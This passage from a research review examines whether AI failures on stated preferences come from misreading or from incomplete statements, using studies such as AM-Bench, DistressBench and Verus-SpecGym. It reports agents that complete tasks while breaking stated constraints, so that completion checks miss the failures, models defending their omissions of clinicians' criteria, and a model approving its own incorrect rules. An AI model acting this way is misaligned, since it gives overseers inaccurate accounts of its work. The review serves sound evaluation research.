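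A model may also reach the right judgment but report the wrong one. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked small open models whether a proposed answer was correct, and varied only how the models had to reply (*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*). When the models had to reply "no" to mean "correct", their verdicts barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.617, where guessing gives 0.5).

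Jang and colleagues then predicted correctness from the models' internal activity, after removing the patterns that changed with the instructions but not with the answer under review. This predictor reached 0.781, so the internal activity was a better guide to correctness than the models' verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5's contradictory answer about a HealthBench criterion may be a similar case. Asking a judge the same question in both directions is an easy way to look for such errors.

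### Adding or removing a sentence

The opposite test keeps the same model and changes the statement. If the news app's user adds "unless it's about AI" and the model's decisions improve, the original statement was probably incomplete.

Removing a sentence is easier, because the researchers know what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks with incomplete instructions. When the constraints on a task were missing or vague, the share of runs that met them fell by 73.0 percentage points, but the share of completed tasks fell by only 2.1. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the constraint checks, so checking only for completion would have missed the failures.

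*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that search the web and write long reports. Leaving out or obscuring one key detail often lowered the share of the user's needs that a report covered, but didn't significantly change the accuracy of its citations. Agents that did better on complete requests generally lost more points on the least complete ones, so a better interpreter doesn't make a complete statement less important.

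Adding a sentence is riskier, because somebody has to decide what to add. A person who has just seen a wrong decision will tend to write a sentence that fixes that decision, so researchers should score the new statement on other cases. The sentence may also give the answer away, or it may only repeat part of the original statement that the model had overlooked. If it only repeats, the improvement is evidence of misreading. As a control, researchers can add a sentence of the same length that restates what the person already said.

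### Crossing statements with readers

Changing only the statement or only the reader can give the wrong proportions. A two-by-two experiment changes both. It uses the original statement and a completed one, and gives each to the model and to the best other reader available. In the invented example, the completed statement makes the person's usual answer clear, and the model gives that answer a probability of 90%. The average losses in bits are:

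| | Original statement | Completed statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.103 | 0.310 |
| The best possible reader | 0.881 | 0.286 |

Completing the statement saves the model about 0.79 bits, more than the 0.595 bits that the original statement had lost. The saving is larger because the model was overconfident about the vague statement, and the same confidence is nearly right for the completed one. A researcher who changed only the statement would therefore blame it for some of the model's misreading. Changing only the reader could cause the opposite mistake if the test used the completed statement, because the better reader then saves just 0.024 bits and the model would seem hardly overconfident.

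If the completed statement helps the better reader but not the model, the model can't use what it has received, as happened with people's earlier choices between kidney patients. If neither completing the statement nor using a better reader helps, probably either the person is inconsistent or the reference answer doesn't reflect what they want.

An ideal reader isn't available, so a panel of people and several models would have to stand in for one. Each reader would predict the person's answers to the same cases with no statement, with the original statement, with the completed version and with the restated control. The human readers would not know the person's answers, and the person would answer all the cases twice.

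None of the main studies of preferences used this full design. Yang and colleagues came close in another experiment, where they gave original and revised versions of 1,579 questions to the same five models. The revisions cut misreading from 4.16% to 2.31%. Nearly all the revisions kept the question and added a line about the kind of answer wanted, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer."

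Clearer wording reduced misreading by 4.96 points for Nemotron, 2.62 for Mistral and 0.40 to 0.69 for the other three models. Those three had usually understood the original wording, which suggests that a careful reader could have too. Many of Nemotron's errors were therefore interpretation failures, even though a clearer message fixed them. The experiment had no human readers, and the intended meanings came from the datasets, not from people's preferences.

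### Criteria that models recognize but don't prefer

A model that breaks a rule may have misread it, or may never have received it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 718 simulated conversations in which a user is in a crisis involving suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, clinicians revised and extended a model's draft list of criteria. The 25 models tested wrote their replies without seeing the criteria. The median model earned 71.4% of the available points, and the clinicians' own example replies earned 98.7%.

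For criteria that a model's reply had missed, the researchers then showed the model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion, and asked which message was better. Separately, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. The final analysis covered 21 models and 3,687 missed criteria.

For 85.0% of the lost points, the model picked out the clinician's reply when given the criterion but didn't prefer that reply without it. For 4.1%, it couldn't tell which reply met the criterion. For the rest, it preferred the clinician's reply even without the criterion. So the models rarely failed to understand what the clinicians wanted. Most of the lost points look like specification failures, because the models' instructions asked only for a helpful assistant and left out the clinicians' standard.

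The 85.0% is probably too high, because the models may have rejected the clinicians' replies for other reasons. When Rein and colleagues used another model's compliant reply instead, models chose the alternative in 34.0% of comparisons, up from 10.4%. Length also mattered, though models still chose their own reply 92.8% of the time when the two were similar in length.

Recognizing a good reply is also easier than writing one. In 300 conversations, a model preferred the clinician's reply to its own and named what its own lacked. When the researchers gave the model that explanation and asked for a new reply, the new reply met the missed criterion only 53.2% of the time. Adding criteria to the instructions would therefore probably fix some failures and leave many others.

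The models often defended their omissions. For criteria about practical sources of help, they argued in 39.4% of their explanations that the omission was right. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the clinicians had the better standard, since their test can't settle a clinical question. If the clinicians' standard applies, the models' defense doesn't change where the failure lies.

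Rein and colleagues also found a gap in their own criteria. The clinicians agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had identified the user's distress. They agreed no better when the user stated the distress openly, or when the criterion quoted the user's words. This was probably because the instructions never specified whether a reply had to name the danger or could show recognition by acting on it. Either reading was reasonable, so this is a specification failure.

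### Searching the statement for evidence

An auditor can check, without an experiment, whether the statement contains the information that the decision required. The auditor shouldn't know the outcome. When Su and colleagues' auditor could see participants' answers and the model's predictions, it found usable evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and 15% of the wrong ones. In the blind audit, the shares were about 53% and 51%. Hindsight probably explains much of the difference between the audits, but perhaps not all of it, because they used different standards of evidence.

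A blind audit can still miss a hint or treat a loosely related remark as evidence. Its results also depend heavily on the instructions, as Beesetty (2026) found in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, which used mathematics problems in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the errors of 12 models for cases where a model identified a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether answers were correct (kappa = 0.932), but only slightly more than expected by chance on whether a wrong answer showed this failure (kappa = 0.093).

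The category was usable. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.659, excluding cases the second group found unclear. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt used a broader definition and told the model to look for evidence of every kind of failure, which may have made it more likely to find some.

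Half of the errors also fitted more than one category, and the procedure recorded only the first match, so the share of errors with this label ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order of the checks. Su and colleagues' error tree has less of this problem, because an error can't come from both a lack of evidence in the interview and misuse of that evidence.

Two of the mathematics problems were misstated, but the inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, usually attributed the failure to the models answering them. The English text said that each of a man's dogs had "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The expected answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 27 of the 32 affected answers as dropping or misusing part of the problem. The two groups of native speakers marked 4 and 8 that way.

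Experts also have trouble identifying the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), they labeled failures in multi-agent systems. Before any discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step where the failure began. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), one difficulty is that annotators can't rerun a task with the suspected mistake corrected. *DoVer* (2025) intervenes in the failed run instead of relying on a label. Rewriting a person's statement and rerunning the interpreter applies the same idea to preferences.

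### Checking for contradictions

Consistency checks, such as Ford and colleagues' comparisons of dollar values, can reveal a problem with the interpreter even when the statement is vague, but passing them is much less informative. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote programs from descriptions that lacked necessary details. Depending on the model and the type of gap, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. The model had filled the gap the same way each time, so the agreement between its programs gave no sign that anything was missing.

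*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers an explanation for why disagreement between readings is better at finding ambiguous statements than incomplete ones. An ambiguous request can be read in several ways, so different attempts may pick different readings. An incomplete request contains no trace of the missing fact, and a model can assume a value without mentioning it.

### Showing the person the reading

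The most direct test is to have the interpreter write out its reading of what the person wants and show it to them before any decision. For the news app, it might write, "You don't want finance stories, even about AI companies." If the reader points out that their statement made an exception for AI, the interpreter misread it. If they say they hadn't thought of AI companies, the statement was incomplete. If they confirm the reading but later accept such a headline, they may have misdescribed their preferences or changed their mind, and a retest can help tell which.

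People may also accept a reading because it sounds reasonable, as some participants in the resuscitation study may have done. Silence is even weaker evidence that a reading is right, because the person may never have looked at it. Including a deliberately wrong reading would show how carefully people check.

A model's written reading of a request may also differ from the one it acts on. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), models turned complete descriptions of programming problems into formal rules for valid inputs and correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote correct rules for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, yet it solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written incorrect rules. It evidently understood many of those problems better than its rules suggested.

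Asking the model to check its own reading helps only partly. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own incorrect rules, it approved 25.7% of them. Examples that the rules should have rejected were particularly useful for finding mistakes. Without those examples, the model's success rate would have appeared to be 76.6%. For a news reader, this suggests showing a few headlines that the model would reject along with those it would accept.

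### The eight cases compared

The table compares eight uses of a stated preference and the evidence on what went wrong in each. "Both" means researchers found signs of both failures, not that they measured how much each contributed.

| Case | Form of statement | Reference answer | Main test used | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and moral judgments (GATE) | Written answers to a model's questions, or a paragraph | The person's judgments of test cases | Same reader with different statements, then a new reader | Specification in people's own paragraphs, and possible misreading by the newer model |
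| Survey answers and games | Two-hour interview | The person's answers, repeated after two weeks | Retest, and a new reader for the same interviews | Mostly specification in the games, unclear in the surveys |
| Personal dilemmas | One-hour interview | The person's choices, collected once | Audits for evidence, one of them blind | Mostly specification, mixed with unmeasured inconsistency |
| Dollar values | Short description of an invented customer | None | Consistency checks | Contradictory readings, some of them perhaps defensible |
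| Written principles | Constitution or model specification | None from the authors | Several readers, and rewritten rules | Both |
| Rubrics | List of criteria | Experts' ratings or verdicts | Same judges with rewritten clauses | Both, with unclear wording in some clauses |
| Group decisions (Habermolt) | Interview and saved memory | None, apart from a few corrections | Showing users their agents' opinions | Both, from a small number of complaints |
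| Incapacitated patients | Directives, remarks and stated goals | Choices in hypothetical scenarios | Human readers against a general rule | Unresolved, because no study separated the two |
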